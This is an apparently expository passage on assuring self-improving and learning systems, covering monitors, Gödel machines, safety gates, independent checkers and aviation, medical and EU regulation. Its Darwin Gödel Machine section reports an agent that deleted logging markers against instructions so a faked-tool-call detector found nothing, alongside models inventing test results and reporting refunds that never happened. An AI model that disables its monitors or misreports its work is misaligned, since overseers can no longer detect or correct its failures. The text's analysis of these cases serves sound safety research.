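With an environment model, the monitor can reach a verdict earlier. If the robot is still 40 steps from the shelf at step 170, it cannot meet the step-200 deadline according to the model, so the monitor can report a violation 30 steps early. The verdict is wrong if the building has a shortcut that the model leaves out. A shield uses a model in the same way to block actions that could lead to an unavoidable collision. Both results are stronger than "no violation so far", but they depend on the model, as a proof does.

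The monitor's verdict on the rule against collisions is still "undecided" after 30,000 clean crossings, as it was after ten. The longer record is better evidence only if the statistical assumptions of the zero-failure rule hold, and the monitor can't check them.

### Why a system cannot prove its own reasoning sound

A system that verifies itself might try to prove that its verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose the verifier works in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), T can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

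Löb's theorem (1955) extends this to individual statements. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", T can already prove P. Let P be "entering at distance 3 is safe". Before the robot has a proof of P, it might want to show that any proof it finds later can be trusted. It can show this in T only if T already proves P. T therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs can be trusted.

Gödel's result follows if P is a false statement such as "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that "0 = 1" has no proof in T. It would then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because an if-statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, T would prove 0 = 1, so T would be inconsistent.

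These theorems allow a lot of self-verification. The robot can prove the warehouse theorem in T, and a simple program can check that proof line by line. A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency either. Engineers who verify the robot from outside face the same limit, so at some point people have to trust a system that can't prove its own consistency. For an ordinary verifier, a programming error or a wrong assumption about forklifts is far more likely to cause trouble than an inconsistency in arithmetic. The limits matter most when a system relies on its own proofs to justify replacing itself.

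### A machine that proves each change useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a system in theory. A Gödel machine starts with a policy and a program that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite both. Before it does so, it needs axioms that describe:

- its hardware and its own initial code
- the costs and rewards of its actions
- what it may assume about the environment
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
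- the utility function it has to maximise

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine switches to a new program only when it finds a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than letting the current program continue its search. Continuing the search includes finding better programs later, so the proof also shows that waiting for an alternative isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the machine can't prove their consistency from those axioms. Löb's theorem adds a difficulty, because the machine has to predict the effects of later changes without being able to assume in general that what it later proves will be true.

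The proof also depends on the axioms about the environment. If one axiom limits forklifts to one cell per step, a machine that controls the robot could correctly prove that lowering the entry distance from 5 to 3 saves time without risk. If the real forklifts were faster, that change would lead to collisions even though the proof was valid.

Some changes may be easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of part of the proof search, which is clearly worth the short time the change takes. But the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, however much computing power it has. He sees little reason to worry, since humans can't do much without a proof either. But he underrates testing, which is how people decide on most changes to software.

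### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the requirement for proof because they consider it impossible to meet in practice. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their coding agent edits its own Python code, while the language model inside it stays fixed. They test each new version on tasks from a coding benchmark. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

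The system keeps every new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outperform its parent, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a better one later. This rule therefore ensures only that the agent still works after any single change.

Zhang and colleagues found the scores noisy, because the language model's answers vary from run to run. Testing was also expensive, so they used 10 tasks to screen each version, 50 more for those that passed and, on SWE-bench, 200 for the strongest. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the apparent gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. But much of the improvement was real, since the version selected on SWE-bench scored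 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection.

A separate experiment revealed a more serious weakness. The language model sometimes made up results for software tests it had never run, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. The agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a detector counted this as a faked tool call. One version achieved a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. A version that did not cheat scored 1.67, so a rule that kept the highest-scoring version would have chosen the one that disabled the detector.

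The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report more frequent cheating when the code was visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent cheating, because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced. The warehouse robot could defeat a monitor in the same way if the monitor got its forklift distances from a log that the robot could edit.

The scores also don't show that the agent understood its failures. In most rounds, the system shows a model one failed task and asks it to suggest an improvement. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He used the public logs to check whether the next version repaired that task more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 suitable changes, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical change on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke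 about six. In a simulation where changes had no benefit on average, selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that Zhang and colleagues observed.

Because the simulation took its settings from the same runs, it shows only that selection could explain the result. This comparison would also miss a general improvement if it helped all failed tasks equally. Still, a good score after selection is evidence about the selected version and offers little assurance about the next change.

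*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a score for a whole line of descendants to guide its search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also change the procedure they use to modify themselves. The more an agent can edit, the harder it is to keep the test and its records out of the agent's reach.

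### Learned gates and sound verifiers

Developers can also put a gate between each proposed change and the running system. A learned gate is a classifier trained on examples to accept or reject changes. A sound verifier accepts only changes it has proved safe. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that sound verifiers can keep a system both safe and improving over an endless series of changes, but learned gates can't.

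Let fₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all the fₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all the tₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes. If safe and unsafe changes look similar enough to the gate, then

tₙ ≤ C · fₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how far the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. A gate that becomes stricter with unsafe changes must therefore become stricter with safe ones.

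Suppose the gate sees one score per change, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. The best possible gate accepts 39 per cent of safe changes if it admits 10 per cent of unsafe ones, 9 per cent if it admits 1 per cent, and 0.3 per cent if it admits 0.01 per cent. Now suppose fₙ, the probability of admitting an unsafe change at step n, falls as 1/n². With β at 0.75, tₙ, the probability of accepting a safe change, is at most C/n^1.5. These bounds add up to about 2.6C over all n, so the expected number of safe changes the gate accepts stays finite however long the system runs.

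The theorem assumes that fₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate may meet both requirements with a slower schedule, such as 1/(n ln² n). Progress is then very slow. In the one-standard-deviation example, a gate with a total risk budget of 1 can accept at most about 87 safe changes in a million steps.

The theorem also assumes that the two groups of changes stay the same, although Scrivens extends it to relax this assumption. fₙ measures the risk only for changes that are unsafe, so if the system learns to propose fewer unsafe changes, the actual risk falls even though the gate is no stricter.

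The theorem's most limiting assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap. In this framework every change is either safe or unsafe, so a safe change and an unsafe one can't have identical parameters. A gate can fail to distinguish them only if it uses a summary of the parameters. The verifier also makes a yes-or-no decision, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the parameters themselves. The theorem therefore covers only gates that have too little information. It doesn't rule out a learned gate that uses every parameter, although trials alone could never show that such a gate's error rate was exactly zero.

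In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 learned gates on a controller with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot round three obstacles. None met both requirements. One gate, trained beforehand, accepted 37 per cent of unsafe changes on average, and another, retrained during the run, soon rejected almost everything. At least ten of the 18 read all 240 parameters, so the theorem doesn't explain their failure. Scrivens inferred from roughly constant error rates that risk would grow without limit. But a few hundred steps can't show whether the total risk over an endless run is finite, and most of the gates had no mechanism for becoming stricter over time.

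The verifier starts from a controller that clears the obstacles by a margin m on 100 set journeys. If a change of size x in the parameters can move the robot's path by at most Lx, every controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original's is also safe on those journeys. With m at 0.326 and L at 44.57, this distance is 0.0073. Checking whether a change stays within it took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

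The verifier accepted all 500 changes it was given and made no errors. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the learned gates. At the larger size, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million. An accepted change also isn't necessarily an improvement. When Scrivens searched for improvements inside a ball, performance rose by about 3 per cent. A chain of ten balls, with the controller rechecked at each move, raised it by about 10 per cent.

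The guarantee depends on L, which in this experiment was estimated at 2.5 times the largest value found in a sample of changes. For another controller with 240 parameters, the provable value was 141, which would shrink the ball to about a third of its size. Scrivens used provable values in other tests, with up to 17,408 parameters. When L is only an estimate, the verifier may not be sound. In a test with a simulated arm and obstacles, one run in five produced six false acceptances in 400 checks.

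Scrivens also tried the method on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, again with an estimated L. In the first test, a version counted as "safe" if it passed 10 prompts. With 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 versions given the full safety test failed, and so did the final model. Scrivens presents these runs as a test of the mechanism, not of the model's safety.

The method could still be useful for a warehouse robot that learns every night. If engineers had verified one policy and could prove a value for L, they could immediately approve each new policy within the radius and would need a new proof only for a policy outside it.

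### What an independent checker adds

Two modest claims can sometimes support a much stronger one. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, defines perfect software as software that never fails in operation, however long it is used.

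In the warehouse, A could be the learned policy and B a simple guard that blocks "go" when a forklift is too near. A collision requires both to fail. Since a perfect guard never fails,

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The equality holds if A's failures are independent of whether B is imperfect. If A fails in one crossing in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The true rate may be lower, because even an imperfect guard will stop some collisions.

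This greatly reduces the number of trials needed. By the zero-failure rule, engineers need about 3,000 clean crossings to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for A, but about 300,000 to support 1 in 100,000 directly. They can't get the 1 in 100 from crossings, however, because it expresses how confident they are in the guard's proof, its assumptions and its construction.

Multiplying the failure rates of two fallible channels usually gives the wrong probability that both will fail. Rushby notes in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that the product needs an extra term for the tendency of both channels to fail in the same situations. Suppose a tenth of crossings are difficult because a pallet hides part of the aisle. Channel A fails in 1 per cent of these and channel B in 10 per cent, independently of each other, and neither fails elsewhere. Overall, A fails in 1 crossing in 1,000 and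 B in 1 in 100, but they fail together in 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as the product suggests.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem because B's imperfection is fixed, however difficult a crossing is. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, describe the product as a bound "at the aleatory level", meaning that it covers the chance variation between crossings when engineers know both probabilities. In practice, engineers have to estimate these probabilities, and one mistake can affect both estimates.

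Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that forklifts are faster than the designers of both channels assumed. If they are, the guard is imperfect and the policy fails in one crossing in ten. If they aren't, the guard is perfect and the policy never fails. Averaged over both possibilities, the policy still has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the guard still has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. But the chance that the policy fails and the guard is imperfect is now 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. This equals the policy's failure rate alone, so the guard has not improved the bound.

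A checker that shares the system's environment model or learned from the same data can fail in this way. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, restricts the product bound to special cases in which B is simple enough that it might be perfect. If B is a second language model that has already missed some errors, the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is just A's own failure rate.

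Developers can still measure how often such a checker misses the system's failures. If it misses 39 per cent of them, as the terminal agents' own checks did, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 1 in 2,600. The measured miss rate includes the effect of any weaknesses the checker shares with the system, but it applies only to conditions like those of the measurement.

To justify the figure of 1 in 100,000, the warehouse engineers would have to look for assumptions the policy and the guard share. They could give the guard its own light beams and base its entry distance on the forklifts' maximum speed rather than on speeds the robot has observed. If neither the policy nor the guard can detect people on foot, both would still fail when someone walks into the aisle.

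## What outsiders can see, and what regulators accept

If the engineers had written down what the warehouse policy and its guard can each detect, an inspector could compare the two designs and find out whether both miss people on foot. Without those records, the weakness might become apparent only when someone walked into the aisle. The three approaches leave different records, and outsiders can read them at different times.

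| Approach | What an outsider can inspect | When | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment verification | Rules, environment model, proofs and test records | Before release | Why the learned policy acts as it does, and whatever changes later |
| Self-verification | Error estimates, confidence scores and the system's account of its work | During operation | Whether these match the state of the world |
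| Outside monitor | The monitor's rules and code, and its log of blocked actions | Rules before release, log during operation | Dangers that its sensors miss, and why the learner proposed the blocked actions |

### Reading the argument but not the policy

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* why a learned component stays opaque even when its developers document everything around it. Engineers of ordinary aircraft software derive detailed requirements from general ones and can show which general requirement each detail serves. But a learned network may have thousands of weights, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement, such as one about stopping distance. The FAA concludes that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned components.

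Inspectors also lose a familiar measure of how thorough the tests were. Testers of ordinary code record how much of it their tests have run, and the code that hasn't run shows them what to test next. In a neural network, almost every input uses all the neurons, so a single test can score 100 per cent. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, in their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), cite evidence that activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. They would rather measure which situations the tests covered. In the warehouse, an inspector could ask whether any trial included a forklift that started from rest at distance 3.

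Safety engineers usually list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a learned component's abnormal behaviour in advance, and suggests extensive stress testing instead. An outsider can therefore dispute the rules, the model and the choice of tests before release, but has to infer the policy's behaviour from proofs and test results.

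### What a self-check leaves behind

A self-checking robot can report that its crossing times now match its predictions. This report is more up to date than any certificate, but an inspector can't tell from it whether the sensors missed a forklift or whether the robot avoided the slow corridors.

A language model leaves a written account of what it did and why, which looks easier to audit. Such accounts can be wrong, as when the airline agents reported refunds that were not in the database. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a more basic objection from Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team. He argues that a model produces its intermediate steps the same way it produces its answer, by predicting the next word. The steps may then be an explanation made up after the model reached its conclusion, rather than a record of how it got there.

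Developers nevertheless monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer, since it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Outside reviewers who depend on written reasoning have the same difficulty, and they usually see less of the text than the developer does.

### Making a self-check auditable

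An inspector needs the evidence behind a verdict as well as the verdict. For a crossing, the robot should store timestamped sensor readings, the version of the policy and the action it took. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide for such recording, for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. The robot must also be unable to edit the log. Otherwise it could delete evidence, as the self-modifying coding agent did when it removed the markers that exposed its faked tool calls.

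The record must also state the assumptions behind each reading or prediction. Zheng and colleagues want components to pass on their uncertainty, the source of their information and the conditions under which it is valid. When those conditions fail, a component should report "unknown" instead of its best guess. An entry in the robot's log might read "nearest forklift at distance 4, from light beam 2, valid for forklifts that move at most one cell per step". A reader who knew that faster forklifts had arrived would see that the entry was no longer enough to justify a crossing.

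Some verdicts can come with a certificate that a separate program rechecks. Zheng and colleagues call this "certificate-producing AI". They compare it to checking each translation a compiler makes from code into machine instructions, so that engineers don't have to prove the compiler is always right.

In the warehouse example, suppose the model has 60 states, each a combination of robot position and forklift distance. To certify that its new entry rule is safe in this model, the robot submits a list of 57 states. The checking program confirms that the list includes every permitted starting state and neither of the two collision states. It then tries every action the rule allows from each listed state, together with every possible forklift movement, and confirms that the result is also on the list. This takes a few hundred steps at most. If every check passes, the robot can never reach a collision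 in that model, and the inspector doesn't need to know how the robot found the list.

The inspector still has to trust the checking program and the model. A correct list of 57 states is no evidence of how fast the real forklifts are, so the inspector needs the log as well as the certificate. Many useful verdicts can't have a certificate of this kind. For example, no program can recheck a claim that a customer was satisfied unless somebody first defines satisfaction in terms of recorded facts.

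### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The FAA's roadmap, whose first version is dated August 2024 (FAA, 2024), separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and the FAA has not yet turned this distinction into detailed rules.

The FAA expects its current regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although developers need new methods to show that they comply. Developers must consider the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. A company may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA recognises that this limits how often a company can update its system, and wants methods that adjust the assurance effort to the size of the revision.

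Nobody can qualify every version of a system that changes as it works, so assurance for learning AI would have to cover the learning process. The FAA regards this as a research topic and says new regulations might require active monitoring and recurrent certification. By this standard, a warehouse robot that trains at night and then waits for approval is a learned system with frequent updates, but it would be a learning system if it adopted each new policy without approval.

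The FAA also asks people to treat AI as a tool, not a person, because the designer is responsible for showing that it is safe. The designer can use a system's report that it has checked itself as part of the evidence, but can't transfer that responsibility to the system.

European guidance sets limits according to how much harm a failure could do. Aviation uses five assurance levels, from A for components whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA says it will at first accept components trained on labelled examples only below level B. For components trained on unlabelled data, where assurance methods are less mature, it will accept only level D, which corresponds to minor effects. EASA expects to revisit these limits as experience grows.

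EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and highly automated systems that may operate with no person present. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. Developers can train a policy by trial and error and freeze it before use, so including reinforcement learning doesn't by itself mean that Issue 03 would allow systems that learn in flight.

EASA is also drafting formal rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says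 its current proposal does not permit continuous learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would train offline and introduce each update through a documented change process, while monitoring the system in service for deviations.

People still disagree about how much opacity to tolerate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. In its concept paper, EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Read strictly, the pilots' position would exclude most large neural networks, while EASA's could allow one behind a well-understood guard.

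The American body SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have a working group on a joint industry standard that is meant to supply more of the detail. Grosvenor and colleagues described the standard as still in development in 2026.

### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

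In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that a plan for changing a device describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the way updates reach users. A plan may include automatically installed updates, but the device's intended use has to stay the same. The FDA thus approves a procedure in advance, and the maker has to show that each new version followed it.

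The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to deal with any that remain.

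These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The original Act counted medical devices among those products.

Rules for making medicines may turn out stricter. ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, quotes a draft annex to the EU's manufacturing rules under which models that keep learning after deployment should not be used in critical applications. ISPE's own guide suggests that companies control both the model and how it adapts. It also reports that few companies have adopted such systems, mainly because an automatic update that no person has verified could affect product quality or patients.

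### Retraining a scan reader on hospital data

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected brain bleeds on CT scans of adults, so that radiologists read those scans first. The current version finds 92 per cent of bleeds. The company wants to retrain it on scans from the hospitals that use it, so it asks the regulator to approve a change plan along with the device.

The plan must first state what may change. Here, retraining may alter the network's weights, but the software will still be used only to look for bleeds in adults on the approved types of scanner. To use it on children, the company would have to apply again.

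Labels are also easy to get wrong. Suppose 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 920, and radiologists find 50 of the other 80. The hospitals' records will then list the remaining 30 patients as healthy. A company that tested its software against those records would calculate that the software finds 920 of 970 bleeds, or 95 per cent, when the true figure is 92. Retraining on the same records would also train the next version to classify those 30 scans as normal. This is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses. To avoid it, the plan could require specialists who haven't seen the software's output to label the scans and to check later records for bleeds that everyone missed at first.

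The plan also has to keep test data separate from training data, as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends for learned models generally. Separating individual scans isn't enough if both sets come from the same hospitals, because the network may learn patterns specific to one scanner or department. The company could reserve all scans from several hospitals for testing only.

Then the company has to set the pass mark and the size of the test. Suppose a new version must find at least 90 per cent of bleeds, with 95 per cent confidence. If it finds 920 of 1,000 bleeds, the lower limit on its true rate is about 90.5 per cent and it passes. If it finds 184 of 200, also 92 per cent, the lower limit is only about 88 per cent and it fails. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, the larger test needs about 20,000 scans to include 1,000 bleeds. A complete plan would include a similar limit for false alarms,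 since software that flagged every scan would find every bleed.

An average can hide a loss for some patients. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 bleeds in the test are on scans from newer machines and 200 are on scans from older ones. A new version that finds 760 of the 800 and 160 of the 200 still scores 92 per cent overall, but it scores only 80 per cent on the older machines, so hospitals that use those machines would get a worse product. The plan therefore needs separate pass marks for the groups that matter, and enough scans from each.

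A separate version for every hospital would fit local conditions better but would be much harder to test. A hospital with 50 bleeds a year in its test set could approve only a version that missed at most one of them. A version that really finds 92 per cent of bleeds would pass about one time in 12. The company would have to wait several years for enough cases or accept weaker evidence.

Finally, the plan should limit how often the company may use the same test set, because repeated attempts give a bad version more chances to pass. It should also say who can withdraw an update and on what evidence. The hospitals need to know which version they are using, and the company should keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse in practice.

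With all this fixed, the company could release a new version every few months without a new review each time. Software that adjusted its weights after every scan would not fit the plan, because each new version would go into use untested.

### Assurance that continues in operation

A change plan says in advance which updates are acceptable. Zheng and colleagues want to extend this idea to the whole argument that a system is safe. They think certification based only on a snapshot before release is poorly suited to systems whose software and surroundings change, and they propose "continuous assurance cases". An assurance case links each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence holds. In a continuous assurance case, records from operation can strengthen, weaken or invalidate a claim.

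For the warehouse, the main claim is that the robot never collides with a forklift. The case would show which parts of the argument each event affects.

| Event | Affected part of the argument | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns a new policy overnight | It never chooses "go" below distance 3 | Verify the new policy; the rest of the proof stands |
| A crossing takes three steps | Crossings take at most two steps | Stop crossing, or raise the entry distance to 4 and verify the policy against it |
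| Forklifts arrive that move two cells per step | Forklifts move at most one cell per step | Raise the entry distance to 5 and verify the policy against it |
| A new sensor reports distance in metres | Every claim that uses a distance | Check the conversion, then each claim that depends on it |

This could save a lot of work, because engineers would repeat only the checks that an event affects. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues say that engineers can replace a component without verifying the whole system again if the new one meets the same guarantees to connected components as the old one. They also warn against combining proofs, trial results and records of interventions into a single confidence score. A high score could hide the fact that a proof depends on an assumption that a recent log contradicts.

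People still have to decide what happens when a claim loses its support. If a forklift moves two cells in one step, the case can immediately mark the collision claim as unsupported, but the robot will keep crossing unless someone has connected that mark to its controls. An outside monitor could do this by blocking "go" whenever the case lacks a valid entry distance, but it would need to act before the robot entered the aisle.

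Zheng and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a tested method. Their open problems include rules for updating such a safety case and ways to combine different kinds of evidence. Some assumptions also can't be monitored, because they depend on physical states that no sensor measures or take too long to evaluate. AI developers are interested in safety cases too, and OpenAI published a text on them in September 2026.

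### Evidence from the developer

Critics object that the evidence a developer gathers about its own product is weaker than an independent review. The developer decides what to log, which incidents count and when to stop collecting data, and it loses money if the results are unfavourable. It may also make honest mistakes. A team that never thought of pedestrians will probably leave them out of the policy, the tests and the monitoring.

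The objection is even stronger when the system supplies the evidence about itself. Grosvenor and colleagues accept that a learned model's confidence is useful evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but say it can't replace an independent check at runtime. They point out that a model's judgment of its own work shares all the model's blind spots. They want reviewers to audit the recorded data, a separate rule-checker's decisions and the results of validated physical calculations instead of a language model's account. They work for the company that built GURU, which follows this design, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But their argument about shared blind spots doesn't depend on that interest, and it agrees with the analysis of the warehouse guard.

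Supporters of evidence collected during operation can reply that an independent review also goes out of date. A review of the robot completed in January doesn't cover the forklifts that arrived in March, while the developer's log includes their speeds. Independent reviewers also already rely heavily on developers. Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that their own products comply, and under the FDA's change plans, the manufacturer does most of the testing. On this view, outsiders don't need to collect all the evidence themselves, as long as they set the criteria beforehand and can recheck the results.

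That reply is convincing only if the developer gives up some control. In the hospital case, an independent body could hold the sealed test scans and run each new version on them, so the company would learn whether the version had passed without seeing the scans. In the warehouse, the light beams could send their readings to the safety inspector as well as to the robot.

Outsiders' ability to judge self-driving cars depends on their access to data. The American insurers' institute could apply its own criteria to Waymo's record but not to the records of Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.
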